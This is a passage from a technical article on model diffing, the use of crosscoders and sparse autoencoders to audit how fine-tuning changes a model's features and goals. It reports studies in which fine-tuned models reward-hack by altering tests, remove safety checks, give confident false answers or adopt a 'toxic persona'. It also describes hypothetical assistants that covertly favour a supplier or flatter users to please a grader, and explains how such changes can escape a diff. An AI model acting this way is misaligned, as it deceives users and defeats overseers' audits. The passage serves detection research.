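The L1 penalty also allows a crosscoder to split one shared concept into two exclusive latents. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and a strength of 3 on some text. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda \cdot 3 \cdot (1+1) = 6\lambda$. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, incur $\lambda \cdot 3 \cdot (1+0) + \lambda \cdot 3 \cdot (0+1)$, which is also $6\lambda$. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss is the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or two exclusive ones.

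An L1 crosscoder is more likely to split a shared concept into two model-exclusive latents when the two models use the concept on partly different texts. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 texts, only in the fine-tuned model on another 20, and only in the reference model on another 20. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, with a shared one for the 80 texts and an exclusive one for each set of 20. The crosscoder can produce the same reconstruction with two latents, each exclusive to one model and active on 100 texts. This incurs the same penalty and saves a dictionary entry. An auditor then sees a latent labelled exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the concept is also active in the reference model on 80 of that latent's 100 texts.

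Minder and colleagues found signs of this in an L1 crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 cases, a latent exclusive to one model and a latent exclusive to the other had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Latent scaling

Their test, latent scaling, takes an exclusive latent's direction in the fine-tuned model and measures how much of it the reference model's activations contain when the latent is active. For a target $y(x)$, such as the reference model's activations, it finds the number $\beta$ that minimises

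$$\sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - y(x)\big\|^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives a term in $\beta^2$, a term in $\beta$ and a constant. Setting the derivative to zero yields

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\cdot y(x)}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

In a simple case, the direction has length 1, the latent's strength is either 0 or 1, and the target contains the concept either at a fixed size $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active texts on which the target contains the concept, so $\beta$ depends on both how strongly and how often the concept is present.

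Minder and colleagues compute $\beta$ for both models and divide the reference model's value by the fine-tuned model's. They use a ratio because directions in superposition overlap, so even a latent specific to the fine-tuned model may have a $\beta$ slightly above zero in the reference model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models use it equally.

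To find out which artefact is responsible, they repeat the calculation with two other targets:

- For the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, the target is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio is a sign of complete shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's activations. A high ratio is a sign of latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept in the reference model.

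A latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In the sales-talk example, the length in the remainder is 0.8 in the reference model and 2 in the fine-tuned model, so the error ratio is 0.4. The latent fails, even though its reconstruction ratio is 0. In the split example, another latent supplies the concept in the reference model on 80 of the 100 texts, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.8. The latent being tested fails too, even though its error ratio is 0.

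### L1 against BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues applied the test to two crosscoders for the Gemma models, each with 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. One used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalize length. Most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed the test, while most of the 134 that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled that way passed.

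The same pattern appeared in other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6, which is more lenient than the test above.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
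| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, further training on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK prevents most complete shrinkage because it doesn't penalize longer directions, so training tends to keep a direction that reduces the error. BatchTopK also discourages the split. In the example with 120 texts, the accurate dictionary of three latents uses one active latent per text, for a total of 120 activations. The dictionary of two uses both latents on the 80 common texts, for a total of 200. The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries, but under BatchTopK the extra 80 activations take places that other latents could have filled.

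A second experiment supports the distinction. Minder and colleagues added selected latents to the reference model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap with the chat model's own predictions. They took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and ranked them by relative decoder norm. With BatchTopK, the top half of the ranking closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while the bottom half closed only 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as with BatchTopK. So in an L1 crosscoder, a high relative decoder norm doesn't reliably identify the latents that make the chat model behave differently.

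The BatchTopK lists are cleaner, but they may be too short. For the Gemma chat model, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had a ratio below 0.2, more than twice the number classed as exclusive. For the Qwen model, the list of exclusive latents was empty, although 22 latents had a ratio below 0.6. That model had gone through extended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Minder and colleagues warn that long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which the rewarded tasks take many steps, could lead models to exploit the reward and act deceptively. If the list were also empty after that kind of training, an auditor would have no exclusive latents to examine even though the model had changed.

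### Competition for dictionary space

One reason the lists are short is that BatchTopK still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2. BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same competition under the L1 penalty. Suppose a latent reduces error by 1.0 and adds 0.4 in penalty for each model it is used in. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 1.2 across the two models, while an exclusive latent lowers it by 0.6. A dictionary with room for everything would include both. When room is short, an exclusive latent has to be useful on about twice as many texts to compete with a shared one.

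They tested this explanation with artificial activations whose true features they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. Real dictionaries are like the second case, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents. This would explain why so many exclusive latents in real diffs are very active and hard to interpret.

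Jiralerspong and Bricken found a related effect in a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Reserving latents for each model shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that appeared in the reserved latents.

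Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward shared latents by selecting the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more exclusive latents, but decoupling affected them more, and the number that passed the test did not rise. The bias therefore helps by keeping false entries off the list.

The latents that remain tend to represent things that occur often. About 40% of the exclusive latents in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's replies in every chat. A change that matters only when an office assistant compares two suppliers would show up far less often. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder because even BatchTopK crosscoders tend to miss such rare changes.

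### A new concept, or an old one in new situations

Suppose the office assistant's reference model represents sales talk when it reads advertisements, and the fine-tuned model also does so when a customer asks for help with an order. The crosscoder assigns each latent a single strength that applies to both models. If it activates the existing shared latent on the order request at a strength of 3, with a direction of length 1, it adds sales talk to the reference model's reconstruction and causes a squared error of 9. If it leaves the latent inactive, it causes the same error in the fine-tuned model's reconstruction. It can avoid both errors by using a second latent that has the same direction but is exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

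This second latent would pass latent scaling. On the texts where it is active, the reference model's activations contain no sales talk, so both ratios are 0. In the earlier example with 120 texts, the accurate dictionary had a latent like this for the 20 texts on which only the fine-tuned model used the concept. The diff correctly reported a difference, but the difference was in when the model used the concept. The test shows that the reference model doesn't use this direction on these texts, but that model may still have the concept.

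Minder and colleagues acknowledge a significant limitation: the crosscoder cannot distinguish "truly novel latents" from "existing latents that have merely shifted their activation patterns". The difficulty arises because a crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes, as Lindsey and colleagues explain when they use one to compare a model's layers. An old concept that becomes active in new circumstances therefore counts as a different feature.

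Minder and colleagues found a Gemma latent that is exclusive to the chat model and responds to personal questions, especially about the model itself. It reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" The reference model was trained on web text, which contains many personal questions, so it probably represents them in some form. The chat model may have acquired a concept of being asked about itself, or it may use an older concept in a new setting. These can be hard to tell apart in practice because the crosscoder would represent either as an exclusive latent.

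Mishra-Sharma and colleagues met the same problem in their comparisons of Anthropic's models. The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the ones they could interpret covered similar topics, such as chatbot behaviour. If fine-tuning had mostly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have had more exclusive latents. When they added truly exclusive features to their artificial data, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions, so this set-up could not explain the symmetry. Removing chat transcripts from the text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left them evenly split between the two models.

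Their simulation with a common pool of features did reproduce it. The features that the two artificial models seldom used together became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model, although neither model had a concept the other lacked. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen with refusals, where the reference model already has a feature for an assistant refusing and fine-tuning makes a similar feature also respond to the user's request.

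This explanation is plausible for Anthropic's models but may not apply to others. The Gemma crosscoders were far from symmetric. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that the symmetry they found comes from details of their models or training set-up.

An auditor can narrow the possibilities further by searching the reference model's directions for a close match to the new latent. Of the 109 matching pairs in the Gemma L1 crosscoder, 60% were active mainly on different texts, and in some pairs the two latents were almost never strongly active together. These pairs look like old concepts in new situations. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no match above 0.9 between the exclusive latents and those with a relative decoder norm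 below 0.6. This counts against the simplest kind of reuse, in which the direction stays the same, but the reference model could still represent the concept along a somewhat different direction or through a combination of latents.

Kassem and colleagues steered the reference model to check whether a direction corresponded to an ability the model already had but did not normally show. If adding the direction produces the behaviour, the reference model's later layers must already be able to act on that direction, so fine-tuning need not have created that ability.

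Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers, which did not share a set of directions. They therefore trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version. Claude then rated how similar the effects were. Many of the latents that an ordinary crosscoder ranked as most exclusive to one model had an identical effect in the other. They caution that even a latent that passes this test is exclusive only as a representation, so finding a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen does not mean that Llama has no concept of it.

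Until an auditor has run such tests, "new latent" means only that the crosscoder needed a separate dictionary entry to describe the fine-tuned model on the diff corpus. A model's goals can change without it learning a new concept. If the office assistant's old latent for persuasion is now active whenever a customer hesitates, that would be more worrying than a new latent for a paper size Acme has just introduced, which would be a change of knowledge. The texts on which a latent is active and its effects on behaviour are therefore better evidence about goals than its label as shared or exclusive.

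### SAEs trained on activation differences

Researchers can avoid much of the competition with shared latents by subtracting the two models' activations before they train a dictionary. A difference SAE reconstructs

$$h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) - h^{\mathrm{ref}}(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Anything both models represent the same way on a text cancels out, so the dictionary does not need latents for it. If the concept of sales talk becomes active on texts about orders, the models differ on those texts, and the dictionary can give that difference a latent. Because latent strengths cannot be negative, a concept that becomes stronger on some texts and weaker on others needs two latents with opposite directions.

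*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up by the team that developed latent scaling, reports that a difference SAE found many more latents specific to the Gemma chat model than the crosscoder did. These latents were easy to interpret and did not have the crosscoder's bias towards frequent patterns. Difference SAEs also captured more of the change in the model's behaviour than the crosscoder did. A version with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activations, still accounted for 76% of the variance in the differences. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method. Kumar's small experiment with database queries supports the same conclusion.

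Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used the method to explain particular changes in Gemma's replies. They chose points in a reply where the base and chat models' next-token predictions differed strongly, and estimated which latents would most reduce the difference. One of these latents affected roleplay. Steering away from it stopped the chat model from speaking in character, while steering towards it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request it would otherwise have refused.

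Another latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the early layers of the base model and the later layers of the chat model, and gave it the start of a reply offering help with any questions. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. This fell to 2% when they steered with the latent. A diff can therefore reveal something that fine-tuning has taught a model not to write. The researchers describe these results, from a two-week project, as preliminary.

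Subtraction also discards information that an auditor needs. If a concept's strength on a text rises from 0 to 3, or from 5 to 8, the difference is 3, and the difference SAE receives the same input in both cases. An auditor therefore has to check the reference model's activations to find out whether the concept was already active there. *What We Learned* also lists a variant called the tied crosscoder, in which the same latent can have a different strength in each model. It could in principle record both strengths, and so distinguish a concept that has become active in a new situation from one that was already active there and grew stronger.

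## What if training only turns up features the model already had?

The reweighting hypothesis is that fine-tuning adds few new features to a model and mostly changes how strongly, and on which texts, the model uses the ones it has. If it holds, a change of goals would seldom appear in a diff as a new latent. For example, an office assistant that came to favour Acme would do so through its existing features for persuasion and advertising, and a crosscoder might learn no latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

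### Evidence for and against reweighting

If fine-tuning created many new features, an SAE trained on the reference model should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations poorly. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested this by replacing chat models' middle-layer activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the models still predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model. The base-model SAE failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much. The test is coarse, because a new feature that matters on one text in ten thousand would hardly affect the average.

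Circuits can also persist through fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines entity tracking, the ability to follow the things a text mentions as their situation changes. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this, but they use mostly the same circuit as the original model. When that circuit was run alone in the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole original model. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuned models' better handling of information about the correct entity's position.

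The results on personas bear more closely on goals. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used saved snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to find when directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour appear. They computed each direction by taking the average activations on replies that showed the trait and subtracting the average on replies that showed its opposite. The first usable directions appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Adding the early directions to the finished chat model still brought out the traits. They conclude that pretraining creates the personas and later training only adjusts how strongly they show. However, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of about 73 degrees), so a direction can steer a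 model without closely matching the final one.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on findings of this kind to propose a general account in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They caution that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in fine-tuning, in which case researchers would mostly find old features even if there were many new ones. They also report mixed results on whether fine-tuning can teach something fundamentally new. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study, but small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch in another. They expect more new learning as developers scale up the training that follows pretraining.

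*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues for a deeper change, concluding that fine-tuning for reasoning "globally reorganizes latent dynamics". It describes step-by-step reasoning as a sequence of internal states. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the patterns of movement between states were more differentiated in the fine-tuned versions than in the base models. Transplanting the fine-tuned models' dynamics into base models improved the base models' performance on hard problems. This reorganisation is compatible with reweighting if the features stay the same and only their order and timing change. But a diff that averages each latent over all the tokens of a text could miss it, because averaging discards order and timing.

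Reweighting is therefore a reasonable default assumption for short fine-tuning and a less safe one for long reinforcement learning.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment, a broad change in behaviour, to features the model already had. They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight fields, including health and personal finance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They also fine-tuned it on secure or insecure code. They then asked each model 44 open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the share of answers that another model judged to be malicious or to promote illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

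In a second experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a malicious character in detail from it. Wang and colleagues infer that the training may have used a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

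The diff used an SAE trained on activations from the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text, on the assumption that the important features form during pretraining. Every latent therefore describes something the model represented before fine-tuning. The diff could show that these existing latents are enough to control the behaviour, but it could not rule out new features formed during fine-tuning.

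Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models and numbered them by rank. They steered the original GPT-4o with a thousand of them and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tried each of the 40 at 15 strengths and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The final list contains the ten latents that misaligned the model most.

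Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the houses they had shot at. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model abandon its rules, and especially to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a lawless character. Its peak strength scored 0.96 at telling these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary requests and 0.93 at telling them from other jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next three latents concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, and the other six include latents for conflict in fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narrative.

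Adding the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o's activations made it answer like a comic-book villain. When offered a wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. In the main set of experiments, the increase in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

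That perfect separation is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had used the misaligned models to select the latent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people. The resulting models produced much incoherent text and some malicious replies, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in them, so an auditor who monitored only that latent would have missed this behavior. Wang and colleagues think it is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

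To find out why fine-tuning turns the latent up, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with it and measured how well the model then predicted the training answers. The prediction error fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. They had changed nothing else in the model, so turning up an existing latent by itself improves the model's fit to the incorrect advice. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous car advice, so turning up the villain latent helps the model predict that advice, and also makes it behave like a villain in other ways.

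### Latents that rise before the behaviour appears

A diff would be most useful if it gave a warning before behavioural tests did. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000, varying the proportion that were incorrect. When 5% were incorrect, the misalignment score was still 0%, but the toxic persona latent had already risen substantially. Misalignment appeared once incorrect answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

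The latent gave early warning of general malice, which is what the 44 questions test. A narrower test for insecure code would also have detected a change before the main score moved, because on a broader set of evaluations, the models trained on mixed code began to write more insecure code slightly before they became misaligned in other ways. But an auditor who did not know that code was the problem would have had no reason to run that test, so the latent still had an advantage.

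The toxic persona latent also rose in a model that scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions of the main test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat, for instance by skipping or altering the tests that check a program. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The latent was more active in this model than in a comparison model trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

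The alarm was correct, because the model had changed for the worse in ways the 44 questions do not cover. It more often confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of an objective. Wang and colleagues then ran a new diff on prompts that bring out these behaviours. Among the hundred latents most active after fine-tuning, they found one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes, and steering the original GPT-4o with either latent made it misbehave in similar ways. As before, they needed prompts that showed the problem to find these latents.

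Activation can also stay high after the behaviour has largely gone. Retraining the insecure-code model on a little over a hundred examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and retraining it on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. But after the health advice, the toxic persona latent did not return to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An auditor who saw only the 0.5% score might have thought the model was fully repaired.

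### Finding the latents without knowing the behaviour

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their diff had an unfair advantage because it started from questions already known to bring out the misalignment. They therefore repeated the ranking using 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent now ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Four of the other six latents ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top thousand.

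An auditor could read descriptions of a hundred latents in a day, and a latent that responds to villains and jailbreaks would stand out. But the variant replaces only the first step of the search. Wang and colleagues do not know how well an auditor without the 44 questions could identify which of those hundred latents cause harm. The variant also needs the fine-tuning data.

They list several other reasons why their audit was relatively easy:

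- A grading model could detect the misaligned behaviour without extensive sampling.
- The fine-tuning was brief, so most of the model's features should have stayed much the same and an SAE trained beforehand could still describe them.
- The training data were narrow and the behaviour was prominent, so it was reasonable to expect the misalignment among the largest changes inside the model.

The Acme assistant would offer few of these advantages. Its preference might affect one order in fifty, and no single order would look wrong to a grader. The training that caused the preference might also have taught the assistant to read invoices, handle complaints and write in a new style.

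### The same search in four open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeats the search on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of their test questions. They added a control that Wang and colleagues' ranking did not have. For each harmful fine-tune, they trained a twin on good advice from the same field, and they ranked latents by the difference between the two:

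$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar f_j^{\,\mathrm{good}}$$

Here $\bar f_j$ is the latent's average strength on the 44 questions. If a latent for medical vocabulary rises by 3 in both twins, the difference is 0 and the latent drops off the list. The twins almost never gave misaligned answers, so the remaining latents should reflect the harm in the advice and not its subject. An auditor of a real model would have such a twin only if someone trained one.

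Among the 7% to 27% of latents that shifted, the researchers read descriptions of the 200 that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Even with the control, most of these had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned such things as the structure of a conversation, the form of the prompt or particular tokens. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay had risen in all four models, while latents for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the assistant's own identity had fallen.

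The researchers chose 126 latents whose descriptions looked promising and steered the aligned models with them. Of these, 25 caused coherent misalignment. The table gives the paper's reported result for each model's top latent and that latent's rank for legal, medical and security advice.

| Model | Latents steered | Caused misalignment | Top latent | Rank (legal, medical, security) | Misaligned answers when steered |
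|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 87, 120, 92 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 32, 130, 166 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 59, 29, 86 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 107, 645, 1,430 | 16% |

The Gemma 3 latent responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Steering with it caused more misalignment than any of the harmful fine-tunes did. This supports the reweighting hypothesis, but with the same limitation as in GPT-4o. The researchers suggest using crosscoders to look for new features.

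Latents that had become less active, which Wang and colleagues did not examine, also mattered. One of these in Llama was a latent for statements about its role as an assistant. When the researchers turned it back up in the model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 23% to under 2%.

The paper also shows that a latent's activation can rise without the associated behaviour appearing. For 23 latents that caused misalignment under steering, the researchers searched a million web documents for the thousand that activated each latent most. Many featured villains, domination or mockery. Fine-tuning a model on these documents raised the latent's activation in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight it rose enough for the latent to enter the top 200. Yet the models did not become coherently misaligned, and they often produced text that resembled web pages.

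Training on cleaned-up versions of such documents, paired with suitable prompts, didn't cause misalignment either, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the documents did, in up to 10% of replies. The researchers suggest that question-and-answer data may connect an existing persona to the assistant role, which training on text about villains would not do. A raised persona latent could mean that the model now behaves like a villain or only that it was trained on a lot of text about villains, so it is a reason to test the model further.

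### Why the order of the list can mislead

Across the four models, a latent's rank did not correlate with how much misalignment steering with it caused. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three fields, but steering with it produced misaligned answers only 10% of the time. In Gemma 3, steering with the jailbreak persona latent produced them 62% of the time, but it ranked no higher than 87th, so an auditor who read only the top fifty entries would have missed it.

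A simple approximation shows how this can happen. If each latent contributes separately to a behaviour $B$, the total change is roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \sum_j \delta_j\, s_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the latent's average rise and $s_j$ is how much the behaviour changes per unit of rise. The list is sorted by $\delta_j$ alone. Suppose that a latent for numbered lists rises by 4 in the Acme assistant and has no effect on which supplier it recommends. A latent for persuasion rises by 0.2, and each unit adds 10 percentage points to Acme's share of the orders. The first latent is at the top of the list and contributes nothing, while the second is far down and moves 2% of the orders to Acme.

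Averaging makes the problem worse for rare behaviour. A latent that rises by 10 on one text in a hundred rises by only 0.1 on average, so it ranks well below a formatting latent that rises by 0.5 on every text.

The ranking is still useful for an initial selection of latents. The researchers looked for a correlation only among latents that ranked in the top 200 in at least one field, out of more than 130,000 in the dictionary, so their result is weak evidence about the latents ranked lower. In GPT-4o, the four latents with the strongest effect all ranked in the first hundred of the thousand that Wang and colleagues steered. If rank and effect were unrelated, the chance of that would be about one in 10,000.

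An auditor can therefore use the ranking to cut the dictionary to a few hundred latents, but then has to consider all of them. Reading their descriptions is a good way to choose which to steer. When the researchers steered 50 random latents from the top 200 in each of three models, the average rate of misaligned answers was at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for latents chosen by description. But the researchers could choose more easily because they knew to look for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. If a model had learned to prefer Acme, the relevant description might be "recommendations" or "office supplies", which nobody would flag.

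Steering every latent avoids this reliance on descriptions but takes a lot of computing. On Gemma 3 27B, testing one latent at one strength took three to five hours, so 200 latents would need 600 to 1,000 hours. This test also shows only what a latent can do when artificially activated. To find out whether it drives the fine-tuned model's behaviour, the auditor must also turn it down in that model. The top latents for Gemma 2 and Qwen failed this second test in some of the fields, even though they had caused the most misalignment in the aligned models.

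### Steering the model from before fine-tuning

Steering made the original GPT-4o act like a villain without any fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues tested reference models using latents that Delta-Crosscoder had identified as specific to the fine-tuned model. Those latents might represent features the original model lacked, since the crosscoder learned its dictionary from both models.

For the most part, the reference models could already act on these directions. Steering them with the harmful-advice latents made them give misaligned answers that they did not normally give. In the experiment with the false fact about cakes, Kassem and colleagues asked the reference model whether professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. It correctly said no, but it said yes when they steered it with the latent from the diff. The liking for cats was an exception, as described earlier.

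If the same holds for goals, fine-tuning can make a model habitually pursue a goal it could already represent and act on. If steering the reference model made it favour Acme, fine-tuning would only have had to make the direction active when an order comes in. The assistant's goals would still have changed, because it would now bring about different outcomes. An auditor would be wrong to dismiss the latent because the old model also responded to it.

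The cake experiment also shows a limit of this reasoning. Steering can show that a model is able to express a belief or goal, but not that the model already had it. The reference model had concepts for cakes, ovens and temperatures, and a direction that combines them may be enough to make the later layers produce the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, even though the model didn't already believe it. Similarly, a direction that combines "Acme" with "recommend" might make the reference model recommend Acme without it ever having had a dormant preference for Acme.

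In other cases, the reference model has the direction but does not respond to it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason at length. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, meaning it abandons a line of thought, typically with the word "Wait", and tries another. Ward and colleagues ran both models on the same reasoning texts and computed a direction for each model from its activations shortly before backtracking began. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

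When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model, it backtracked more, about as much as with its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. They studied only one pair of models, and the direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, so it can be only part of the mechanism. But the base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning changed how the later layers responded to it. A diff that compared only the activations where the direction appears could classify it as shared and miss the change.

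## Could the change lie in how features are connected?

A goal could change the way backtracking did in Llama. The model would keep all its earlier representations, but the layers that turn them into a reply would rely on a different one of them.

### An example with an empty diff

Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan with a serious flaw. The company has fine-tuned the assistant with scores from an automatic grader, and the grader likes praise. At the middle layer, the reference model and the fine-tuned model have the same two latents. One represents that the user needs to hear about the flaw and has a strength of 3. The other represents that a grader would approve of praise and has a strength of 2. A later layer turns these strengths into scores for two possible replies, and the models differ only in the numbers this layer uses:

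$$W^{\mathrm{ref}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W^{\mathrm{ft}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for the user's need and the grader's approval, and the rows for pointing out the flaw and praising the plan. The scores are then

$$W^{\mathrm{ref}}\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W^{\mathrm{ft}}\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

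With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the reference model points out the flaw 95% of the time and the fine-tuned model praises the plan 98% of the time.

No kind of diff shows a change at the middle layer. A crosscoder gives both latents a relative decoder norm of 0.5, and each latent's decoder directions for the two models line up exactly. With a fixed SAE, no latent's average strength changes, and a difference SAE receives only zeros. More text would not help, because a diff runs both models on the same text and fine-tuning left the layers up to that point unchanged, so the activations there are always identical.

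A single flattering review is only a change in behaviour. It would be part of a change in goals if the later layers relied on the grader's approval in the same way when the model wrote code, answered questions or chose which tests to run.

### Where the difference must appear

If a change in connections alters the probabilities a model gives to the next token, it must show up in the activations at some layer or, at the latest, in the output scores. Both models start from the same text, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layers before it, so there must be a first point where the two models' values differ. In the example, they first differ right after the later layer, where the difference is $(0,4)-(3,0)=(-3,4)$. A diff there would show less criticism and more praise.

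This argument applies only to texts on which the models behave differently, so it does not cover inputs the auditor never samples. It also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will understand the difference. An increase in praise, for example, looks like a change of style. The latent for the grader's approval would explain the increase, but it is unchanged at the middle layer, and neither layer's diff shows the connection between approval and praise.

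A change of goals that is "hidden in the circuitry" can therefore mean three things. The change may appear only at layers the auditor did not inspect, which the auditor can fix by inspecting more layers. It may consist of many small shifts. If a thousand latents each rise by 0.01, and each adds 0.4 to the praise score per unit of rise, the score goes up by 4, as in the example, but none of the thousand would stand out in a ranked list. Or the change may lie in the reconstruction error, which no latent describes.

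### How much of the difference the latents hold

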